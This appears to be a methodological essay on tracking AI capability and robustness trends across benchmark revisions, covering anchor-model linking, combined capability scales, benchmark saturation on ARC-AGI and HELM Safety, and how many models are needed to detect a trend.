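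The judge also changed. An August 2025 copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used HHEM-2.1, while the AI Index labels its 2026 chart HHEM-2.3. The old leaderboard calculated every model's rate on the same 831 documents, which all the models had summarised, whereas the new one uses whichever articles each model summarised, leaving out its refusals.

The 2026 chart almost certainly shows results from the new test, because it lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 3.3%, the same rate as in Vectara's announcement. Nine of the chart's 15 models also appear under the same names in the August 2025 copy, so readers can compare their scores directly.

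| Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-4 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The average for these nine nominally unchanged models rose from 2.8% to 4.1%. This increase probably understates the effect of the revision, because a chart of top models leaves out those that did badly on the new test. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hallucinated in 2.4% of its summaries on the old test and in more than 10% on the new one.

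On the old test, the top 15 models in August 2025 had rates between 0.6% and 1.5%, roughly half those in the 2025 edition of the AI Index. A list of top models can only improve as new models join it, so this doesn't prove that typical models hallucinated less. But results on the old test don't show the decline in performance that a reader would infer from the two editions.

### The 1986 reading scores

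The classic case of this problem is the 1986 reading test from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests national samples of American pupils to track changes in achievement. The results showed large declines since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds (Education Week, 1990). However, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes a slight improvement among 13-year-olds.

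Officials doubted that pupils' reading could have worsened so quickly. They asked test publishers and state officials whether other tests had shown similar declines, and Education Week (1988) reported that none had. Possible explanations included sampling methods, question types, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on the day of the assessment.

Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that most members of an expert panel blamed declines in NAEP scores on changes in the test's design and administration. They thought these changes might have lowered the average by hurting poorer students' performance. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real.

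NAEP published its 1986 results late and without comparing them to earlier years. Officials arranged to test more students in 1988 to find out whether the declines in the 1986 scores were real. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analyzes the problem in 257 pages, which gives some idea of how much work an unplanned break in a trend can cause.

NAEP handled a later redesign differently. In 2004 it ran two assessments, one with the new design and one that replicated the old. According to NAEP, comparing the results could detect any shift caused by the redesign, and the replicated assessment linked the new series to results going back to 1971.

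Even a well-run programme can produce two inconsistent records. The National Assessment Governing Board notes that NAEP's long-term series and its newer main assessment use different scales, and that their trend lines "do not quite match up" where they overlap.

AI evaluators have an advantage over NAEP because they can give two versions of a test to the same model. A model with fixed weights learns nothing from either version, provided the evaluator starts each run afresh. Pupils who take both versions may remember questions or get tired, so NAEP compares different groups of pupils.

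### Linking with anchor models

Models that have taken both versions of a test are called anchor models. The analyst plots each anchor's new score against its old score and fits a straight line:

new score = a + b × old score

The intercept, a, moves all the scores up or down. The slope, b, widens or narrows the gaps between them. If b is 1, the revision has shifted every score by a, apart from scatter, so the analyst can add a to the old scores and continue the series.

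Suppose three anchors score 40, 60 and 80 on an old robustness test and 30, 50 and 70 on its replacement. Then the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is −10, so an old score of 70 corresponds to a new score of 60. If the anchors instead score 20, 50 and 80 on the replacement, b is 1.5 and a is −40. Models that improved by 8 points a year on the old test would improve by 12 on the new one. An analyst who corrected only for the difference in averages would see the annual gain rise by 50% at the revision, even though the models were improving no faster.

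The value of b depends on the scale. Analysts often convert percentages to logits, where the logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)), because scores have less room to move near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is the same size as a rise from 90% to about 93%. For time measurements such as METR's time horizons, a logarithmic scale makes more sense. If b is 1 on that scale, the revision has multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

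The nine Vectara models show how a link can fail. The best-fitting line through their old and new hallucination rates has a slope of only 0.23, and the old rates explain about 6% of the variation in the new ones. Without Finix-S1-32B the slope is −0.5, which would mean that models that hallucinate more on the old test tend to hallucinate less on the new one. For gpt-oss-120b, the nine-model line predicts a new rate of 4.0%, but the actual rate is over 10%.

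Much of this failure comes from the choice of models. All nine are in the chart because they had low rates on the new test, and such a narrow range of scores weakens any relationship with the old scores. Vectara re-evaluated many models from its old leaderboard, so a link based on all of them might work better. Other evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing anchors before they see the new scores.

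Anchors should also resemble the models whose scores they will help convert. Vectara found rates above 10% for several reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A link based only on older chatbots could convert those models' scores inaccurately even if it fitted the chatbots perfectly.

Even when b is known to be 1, the analyst has to estimate the size of the shift. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 5 points across anchors, the standard error of the average shift is 2.5 points with four anchors and 1 point with 25. For models that improve by 10 points a year, an error of 2.5 points equals three months of progress.

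Maintainers can also keep some old questions in the new test and use them to link the scores. This helps when old models are no longer available, as long as someone saved their answers to each question. It is risky for robustness tests, because the effect of any training against the old attacks would look like a difference between the tests.

### How many anchors a link needs

METR revised its task suite in January 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026, linked the time horizons of seven models on the old and new suites, using a logarithmic scale.

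The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's horizon is twice another's on the old suite, it would be about 2.3 times as long on the new suite, by the fitted line. A series that doubled every seven months on the old suite would double about every 5.8 months on the new one, provided the fitted relationship holds across the whole series.

A slope above 1 would make sense if the revision lowered weaker models' horizons more than stronger ones'. METR's change of software did lower the horizon of at least one older model, GPT-4o. But the lower end of Costa's interval is close to 1, so the evidence that the scale has stretched is not strong. When Costa left out each model in turn, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275, so no single model accounts for the result.

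Costa also linked MMLU, the general-knowledge test, to a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using six models. The slope was 0.976 on the logit scale, close to a simple shift, but 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. The same scores can therefore look like a simple shift or a large stretch, depending on the scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, more demanding reasoning and different answer options, so even a simple relationship between the scores would not prove that the two tests measure the same ability.

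With so few anchors, even a large stretch is hard to detect. Costa calculates that either link would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 common models for METR's suites and 23 for the MMLU pair, assuming the noise and the spread of old scores stay the same.

The precision of b depends on how widely the anchors' scores vary on the old test, just as the precision of a trend depends on how far apart the release dates are. If METR's anchors were twice as spread out, about ten would give the same precision as 31. An evaluator with time to test only ten models should therefore include weak, middling and strong ones instead of the ten most recent.

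Costa's paper is a single-author preprint, so its numbers are provisional. METR re-estimated 14 models for the new suite, so a larger set of anchors may exist. Costa's regression also treats the old scores as exact. Random errors in those scores normally pull the slope towards zero, while errors common to both suites could push it away from zero. Costa presents the calculation as a diagnostic rather than a full measurement model.

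Many robustness benchmarks have fewer than 20 models in total, so a maintainer who revises one could retest every available model and still be unable to tell whether the scale had stretched by 10%. It may be better to keep running the old version alongside the new one, at least until the new one has a usable history.

### Combining many benchmarks

Linking two versions of one test repairs a single break in a series of scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the idea to dozens of different benchmarks to track AI progress for longer than any one of them lasts. The researchers are from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its regularly updated Capabilities Index.

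They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's general capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ is the logistic function again, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have α equal to 2, and the easy one's difficulty is set at 0. An early model, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 50%, so its capability is 0. A later model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Its capability is 1, because σ(2 × 1) is 0.88. The hard benchmark's difficulty is 0.5 higher, at 1.5, because σ(2 × −0.5) is 0.27.

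A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts its capability at 2, or 0.5 above the test's difficulty. The first and third models have no test in common, but the method can still place them two units apart. It predicts that the first model would score about 5% on the hard test and the third about 98% on the easy one.

The link between the two tests depends on the model that took both. If it had scored 37% on the hard test instead of 27%, perhaps because its developer had trained it on similar questions, the hard test's estimated difficulty would fall to about 1.27 and the third model's estimated capability to about 1.77. A single score that is 10 points too high would reduce the estimated progress by more than a tenth.

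The real calculation reduces this risk by using many overlapping scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks to find the best-fitting values of C, D and α. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these do little to connect the tests. Even so, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score.

The equation does not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. For example, adding the same number to every C and D changes none of the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65.

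Some checks support the combined scale. On average, it explained 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. The researchers also used the scale to look for accelerations in progress.

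Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks. When a new benchmark comes out, most models score close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose a model with a capability of 1 scores 2%. If α is 2, the benchmark's difficulty is about 2.9, but if α is 4, it is only about 2.0. Both estimates fit the score, and only results from stronger models can show which is right. A new attack that defeats almost every model would cause the same problem.

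Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses, so a model can look more capable partly because someone tested it with a better harness. Duplicated tests also count too much. If a designer splits one benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, its questions get double the weight. A collection of robustness tests with five versions of the same jailbreak set would have the same problem.

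### Whether robustness fits on a capability scale

The simplest way to apply this method to robustness would be to add the available robustness tests to the other benchmarks and use the capability tests to link them. Each model would still get only one number, which would be acceptable if robustness rose and fell with general capability, but the evidence for this is mixed.

It is most plausible for tests of changed conditions. For example, a general measure of ability would have predicted much of ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-C. An agent that is better at using tools will probably also recover from more tool errors.

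Resistance to attack depends more on what a developer has trained a model to refuse, and greater ability can reduce it, as Mitra suggested for Gemma 3. GPT-6 Astra was also less safe at high reasoning effort than at low effort.

Trade-offs in training can also move the two properties in opposite directions. According to Stanford HAI, recent studies found that techniques for improving one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse, and that gains in safety can reduce accuracy. If training a model to refuse more requests also makes it less accurate, a single score cannot represent both changes.

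Vectara's old leaderboard allows a rough check of whether more capable models hallucinate less. Ho and colleagues give capability estimates for 17 well-known models, 16 of which also appear on that leaderboard in the same or similar settings. The rank correlation between capability and a low hallucination rate is about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. For example, OpenAI's o3 has a higher estimated capability than GPT-4 (2.51 versus 1.60) but hallucinated in more of its summaries (6.8% versus 1.8%).

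Anthropic's rates fell from 17.4% for Claude 2 to 10.1% for Claude 3 Opus and 4.8% for Claude Opus 4, as the models' estimated capability rose. The results for all sixteen models show that a property can follow capability within one company and have almost no relationship with it across the industry. But sixteen models on a test of summaries are not enough to establish how resistance to attack behaves.

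Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because developers have spent more on both capability and safety in recent years, and any two scores that rise over time will correlate. To test whether capability itself predicts robustness, an analyst would need to compare models released at about the same time, or models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way.

A combined scale can also hide a decline in robustness. If capability tests greatly outnumber robustness tests, they will largely determine each model's combined score. That score could keep rising for years while models became easier to attack, because a few poor robustness results would barely affect the fit. The scale would extend the record of general capability but provide little information about robustness.

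Researchers could instead combine only robustness tests on a separate scale. This requires the tests to rank models similarly, which many of the safety benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' comparison did not. It also requires models with scores on several of the tests. None of the seven models in the 2026 AI Index would satisfy Ho and colleagues' rule on the responsible-AI benchmarks that developers reported, because no model had scores on more than three. Four of the seven would satisfy it on the capability benchmarks.

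The data fall short of what the method needs. With 15 models and ten robustness tests, it has to estimate 15 capabilities, ten difficulties and ten slopes, which leaves 33 unknowns after one test's difficulty and slope are fixed. If developers reported as few results as in the AI Index's responsible-AI table, there would be about 12 scores to estimate them from. At the reporting rate for capability benchmarks, there would be about 86. An independent group that ran all 15 models on all ten tests would have 150 scores and would not depend on what developers chose to publish.

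Another option is to give each model two numbers, one for capability and one for robustness. Ho and colleagues suggest extending their method to several dimensions and cite an analysis in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The second component reflected a pattern of strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics, which was common in Claude models. A robustness component could appear only if the data included enough robustness tests.

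With less data, an analyst could compare each model's robustness score with the score that its capability predicts. Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison for coding and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better. Suppose capability predicts that three successive models will resist 60%, 70% and 80% of attacks, and they resist 50%, 65% and 80%. The shortfall has shrunk from 10 points to zero, which suggests that robustness is improving faster than capability alone would explain.

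The prediction in this comparison has to come from other data. If the analyst fits it to the same few robustness scores, any steady improvement will look like an effect of capability, and the shortfalls will show no trend. The analyst also needs enough comparable robustness scores to distinguish a shrinking shortfall from scatter.

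## How saturation ends a usable record

Once leading models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, a better model has little room to score higher, so later scores may add almost no information. An evaluator who needs eight or nine models to detect a trend has to collect their scores before then, which on some recent benchmarks has meant within little more than a year.

### The usable window

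In the equation used earlier to combine benchmarks, a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability grows. The table shows how this curve distorts steady progress. In this example, ability rises by one unit every year, the test's slope is 1, and a model scores 50% in year 4.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 1.8 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 26.9 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
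| Gain over the year before | – | 2.9 | 7.2 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 15.0 | 7.2 | 2.9 |

The yearly gain grows from 3 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 3, even though the models improve equally fast throughout. A much better model still fails almost every question when scores are near the bottom, and when they are near the top it can improve only on the few questions that earlier models missed.

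The usable window is the period in which scores are neither stuck near the bottom nor bunched near the top. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, generally don't treat scores below 5% on their test as meaningful, because a model can solve a few tasks by luck or crude shortcuts. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, marks scores above 90% as the region where benchmarks stop separating models. With those two limits, the window in the table lasts about five of the eight years. The limits differ between tests. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the window would start above 25%, the score expected from guessing, and faulty questions can put any test's real ceiling below 100%.

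Sampling error also shrinks near the ends of the scale, which partly offsets the smaller change in scores. By the usual formula, measuring the same progress equally well still takes about 13 times as many questions when models score 98% as when they score 50%, and 2.8 times as many when they score 90%.

An S-curve can be hard to recognise in a real record. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores on five well-known benchmarks, with only seven to ten points for each. An S-curve fitted best for three and a straight line for the other two. For MMLU, the general-knowledge test, the S-curve fitted only slightly better than a line. For HumanEval, the programming test, the estimated ceiling was 104%, an impossible score. An analyst with so few points can't reliably predict when a benchmark will saturate.

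### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, they call the benchmark stagnated.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

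index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

The standard error depends on the number of questions, n, but the index uses the square root of n instead. Otherwise, a few enormous benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and would never look saturated. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 92%, using the square root raises the index from 0.05, which counts as low saturation, to 0.86, which counts as high.

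Akhtar and colleagues checked how much such choices matter. When they used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

By the main version of the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those over five years old. That difference was not statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a model that included other features. The figure for young benchmarks is more worrying for trend analysis because testing eight models at four a year takes two years, and more than two in five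 of these benchmarks had already saturated by that age.

Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly because of the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the saturation index for the same scores. But larger tests can also detect smaller differences between models.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they had only four private ones, too few to rule out a benefit from keeping tests private. Reusing a private test also makes it less secret. The first ARC-AGI test used the same 100 private tasks in four competitions, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed 10,000 scores on them. Competitors learned a little from each score about which changes worked.

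Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated at comparable ages. Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as an example of a test that had stayed unsaturated, but a model scored 97.5% on its first version in July 2026. A benchmark can resist saturation for years and then saturate quickly.

Many older benchmarks never had enough results to reach this stage. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks, and only 51% had results from three or more dates. Use was also uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the rest combined.

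Ott and colleagues looked at record scores over time, keeping only series with at least five records over at least a year. This left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks (about 17% of the total). They sorted the series by shape: 460 grew fairly steadily, 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat before a late jump. A plateau can mean that models have reached the ceiling, that methods have stopped improving or that researchers have lost interest. The late jumps show that record scores sometimes stay flat only until a better method appears.

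### ARC-AGI-2's fourteen months

In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The first version came out in 2019 and, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), remained a durable benchmark until 2024. The best score was 20% in the 2020 competition and about 34% in early 2024. Late that year, competitors reached 55.5%. A preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 88%, but on a different set of hidden tasks and at an estimated $20,000 per task.

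ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles. Chollet and colleagues wanted it to have a wider useful range of scores, but at first almost every system scored near zero. As of May 2025, the seven leading systems had scored between 17% and 56% on the first test and between 0.9% and 3.0% on the new one. Two OpenAI models that were 18.5 points apart on the first test tied on the new one.

These scores also show a weakness in the saturation index. If ARC-AGI-2 had 100 tasks, the top five scores in May 2025 would give an index of about 0.96, even though no system did well on the test. An analyst has to look at how high the scores are as well as how close together they are.

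*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry in a public competition had reached 24% by November, though on a separate set of private tasks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that this matched earlier top scores, so several models were already close together near the ceiling. The best score had risen through the whole usable range in about 14 months, at an average of roughly 75 points a year. An evaluator testing four models a year would have recorded only four or five results during that rise.

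### HELM Safety near its ceiling

Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark averages five tests into one score from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *HELM Safety* with results for 24 models, including older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. At launch, they already warned that the top models' high scores pointed to "potential saturation".

Stanford HAI charted the scores of 39 models released from 2023 to 2025. The averages below are calculated from the chart.

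| Release year | Models | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2025 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Two thirds of the models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98. The record supports the modest claim that the average charted model scored higher in 2025 than in 2024. The difference is 0.056, a little over twice its standard error if the models are independent. Much of the difference arises because very low scores disappeared. Without the three weakest models of 2024, that year's average would have been 0.91. The chart includes only two models from 2023, too few to show much about any change before 2024.

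The chart can't show whether the safest models became safer. The best score was 0.98 in both years, and no later model could have beaten it by more than 0.02.

The average hides one test that was still far from saturated. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports each test's results for six leading models in November 2025. On four of the five tests, every model scored between 0.92 and 1.00. On HarmBench, which asks for help with harmful acts such as cybercrime, scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. Because HarmBench is only one of the five tests, that 0.58 gap adds less than 0.12 to the difference between the two models' averages. A history of HarmBench scores alone would be more useful than a history of the average.

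Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* nevertheless marks this version of the test as saturated. That label makes sense if it refers to the leading models, since GPT-5 has almost no room left to improve while weaker models have a lot. The test could still support a trend for typical models after it has stopped being useful for the best ones.

Stanford AIMS fitted S-curves to the individual answers of 81 models on 400 questions. One model got the same result on every question, so the method could not give it a finite ability estimate. If the model passed them all, any sufficiently high ability would fit its answers equally well.

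HELM Safety's version of HarmBench also leaves out the original's 16 attack methods and sends each harmful request directly. High scores on it therefore show that models refuse plain requests, but are much weaker evidence that models resist jailbreaks.

### Time needed and time available

An evaluator can compare the years needed to detect a trend with the years before scores run out of room. The first figure comes from the adapted trend formula. If R points of usable range remain, a simple estimate of the second is:

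years available = R ÷ trend per year

Suppose the best models are 10 points below the maximum score, the scatter is 2 points and the evaluator tests four models a year. If scores rise by 4 points a year, they reach the maximum in 2.5 years and detecting the trend takes about 2.0 years, so there is just enough time. If scores rise by 10 points a year, they reach the maximum in one year, but detecting the trend takes about 1.1 years.

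Setting the two times equal gives the fastest trend that the evaluator can detect before the range runs out:

fastest detectable trend = R³ ÷ (3.3² × 12/k × scatter²)

As before, k is the number of models tested each year. In this example, a trend faster than about 7.7 points a year is too fast to detect. Although a steeper line normally stands out sooner, the score range limits the total rise, so a faster trend leaves fewer models along the way.

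At 7.7 points a year, the range would last 1.3 years, enough for only five models. The formula is unreliable with so few, so it makes sense to also require at least eight models. At four models a year, that takes two years, so scores can't rise by more than R/2 points a year. The table gives both limits for four models a year, and the lower one applies.

| Range left (points) | Scatter (points) | Limit from the trend formula (points a year) | Limit from needing eight models (points a year) |
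|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 80 | 5 | over 600 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 39 | 40 |

On a new benchmark with 80 points of range, an evaluator can therefore detect almost any trend up to 40 points a year, even if the scatter is as large as 20 points. ARC-AGI-2's best scores rose at nearly twice that rate. With 10 points left and a scatter of 5, the evaluator can detect only a trend of 1.2 points a year or less, and doing so takes about eight years.

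Testing more models each year raises both limits in proportion. At 12 models a year, the limits in the first row become 23 and 15 points a year. Testing older models also helps, because their results can fill in the part of the range that scores had already passed when the benchmark came out.

By the same algebra, a 90% chance of detecting a trend across N evenly spaced models requires a total rise of at least 11.4 × scatter ÷ √N, regardless of how much time they span. With eight models, that is about four times the scatter. HELM Safety's leading models have two points left to gain, so eight models would meet this requirement only if their scatter were below half a point.

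These estimates assume a straight line and constant scatter until the range runs out. On an S-curve, gains shrink near the top, so the range lasts longer than R ÷ trend, but each extra year adds less information. Converting scores to logits can straighten the curve, but it also magnifies the error in scores near 100%, so it can't restore information that was missing from the original results.

### Ways to extend the window

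The obvious remedy is harder questions. Kaiyom and colleagues tried this on nine models by adding automatically generated jailbreak text to the HarmBench requests. Scores fell by 26% on average. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped from 0.98 to 0.88, which gave later models six times as much room to improve. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dropped from 0.63 to 0.28, still well above the lowest possible score.

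Making a benchmark harder doesn't always delay saturation for long. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive games whose rules the model has to discover. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By September, the best score had risen to 62.7%, which GPT-6 Astra achieved on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

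Some of that rise may reflect familiarity with the format. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. The Decoder reports that the model's lead over its predecessor was much smaller on another researcher's private set of puzzle games. This suggests that scores on a published format can approach the maximum faster than the underlying ability grows, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained for the test.

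A better plan is to include a wide range of difficulty from the start, as METR did with tasks that take people from a second to many hours. Designers who have only an easy test and a hard one should run both for a while. In May 2025, the first ARC-AGI test could still distinguish between models that its successor could not.

Adding questions of the same difficulty helps when scores are near the maximum, where comparisons depend on a small number of failures. Suppose one model resists 98% of attacks and a later one resists 99%. The later model fails half as often, which matters to anyone defending a system. With 400 attacks, the models fail 8 and 4 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000, they fail 200 and 100 times, and the improvement is clear.

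Robustness tests can also allow several attempts per attack. If attempts are independent, a model that resists each one 98% of the time resists 15 in a row about 74% of the time. A model that resists each one 99% of the time does so about 86% of the time, so a gap of one point grows to 12. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gap may grow less than this. The evaluator would also have to test the old models in the same way.

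Another option is to rotate questions, as MLCommons plans to do with AILuminate's 24,000 prompts. It will retire prompts that nearly every system passes or that duplicate others. After each change, it will recalculate the mix of hazards and difficulty and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

Rotating in new prompts of the same difficulty stops developers from gaining points by training on the old ones, but it doesn't reduce saturation. Harder prompts give scores room to rise again, but they cause a level shift. Suppose a system passes 900 of 1,000 prompts, including 200 that every system passes. If MLCommons replaced those 200 with prompts that the system passes 60% of the time, the system's score would fall from 90% to 82% without any change in the system. The 800 remaining prompts could link the two versions, provided MLCommons published scores on them separately.

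It is too early to know how well this will work. MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system in 2026, and it accepts that AILuminate will lose some of its usefulness over time. AILuminate's high longevity score comes from its BenchRisk rating, as reported by MLCommons itself. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the study behind BenchRisk, drew on the benchmarks' documentation, a list of 196 possible safeguards, and expert estimates of how serious each kind of failure would be. A high rating therefore means that a benchmark's documentation describes many safeguards. It doesn't measure how many years the benchmark's scores have stayed informative.

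## Longer records for claims about pace, acceleration and the future

A benchmark that still has room for higher scores may have enough history to compare two models but far too little to support a forecast.

### Two systems six months apart

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

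The comparison supports the claim that, in this category, the second system took the Institute's experts about 40 times as much effort as the first, but it doesn't establish a growth rate. If effort grew 40-fold every six months, it would grow 1,600-fold in a year, which isn't a reasonable assumption for planning.

In the Institute's other tests, recent systems from different companies needed very different amounts of effort. Suppose the scatter among systems of the same age is a factor of ten, meaning a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Then, even with no trend, two systems picked at random would differ by a factor of 40 or more about a quarter of the time. If the effort needed grew tenfold every year, the adapted formula from earlier would still give a wait of 3.2 years at four systems a year.

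Researchers can't use the trend in general capability to fill in the missing points either. The Institute found that capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. It also warns that progress in safeguards can look rapid or muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

### How the starting date changes the pace

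METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the most closely studied measure of pace in AI. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives its doubling time for three periods, on both METR's old and new task sets. The last column converts the doubling times for the new set into growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
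|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17 times |

The top figure for the new tasks is a hybrid, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by a third, and two models account for much of the difference. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out this flat stretch. On the old tasks, the same two models had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, which suggested progress during 2023.

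Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for the GPT-4 versions and raised those for recent models, including a 55% rise for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and the estimates for the other two periods both fall outside it. This can happen because METR calculates the interval by redrawing tasks and attempts at random while keeping the period fixed. The interval alone therefore makes the pace look better known than it is.

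In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, so the fitted success rates fell too gradually as tasks got longer. This raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress.

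Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party page that reports METR's results, the corrected fit since 2023 gives 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158. That fit also includes newer models, so comparing it with 130.8 days doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. Ho and colleagues get four to five months by converting their combined capability scale into time horizons, but they calibrated the conversion on METR's data.

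Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the 71 substantive quantitative results Costa counted in his audit of the public record on AI progress, 52 came from METR. He points out that repeated measurements from one programme share tasks and methods, so they aren't independent replications.

### Why the newest points are the least certain

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. Lee notes that METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 129 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

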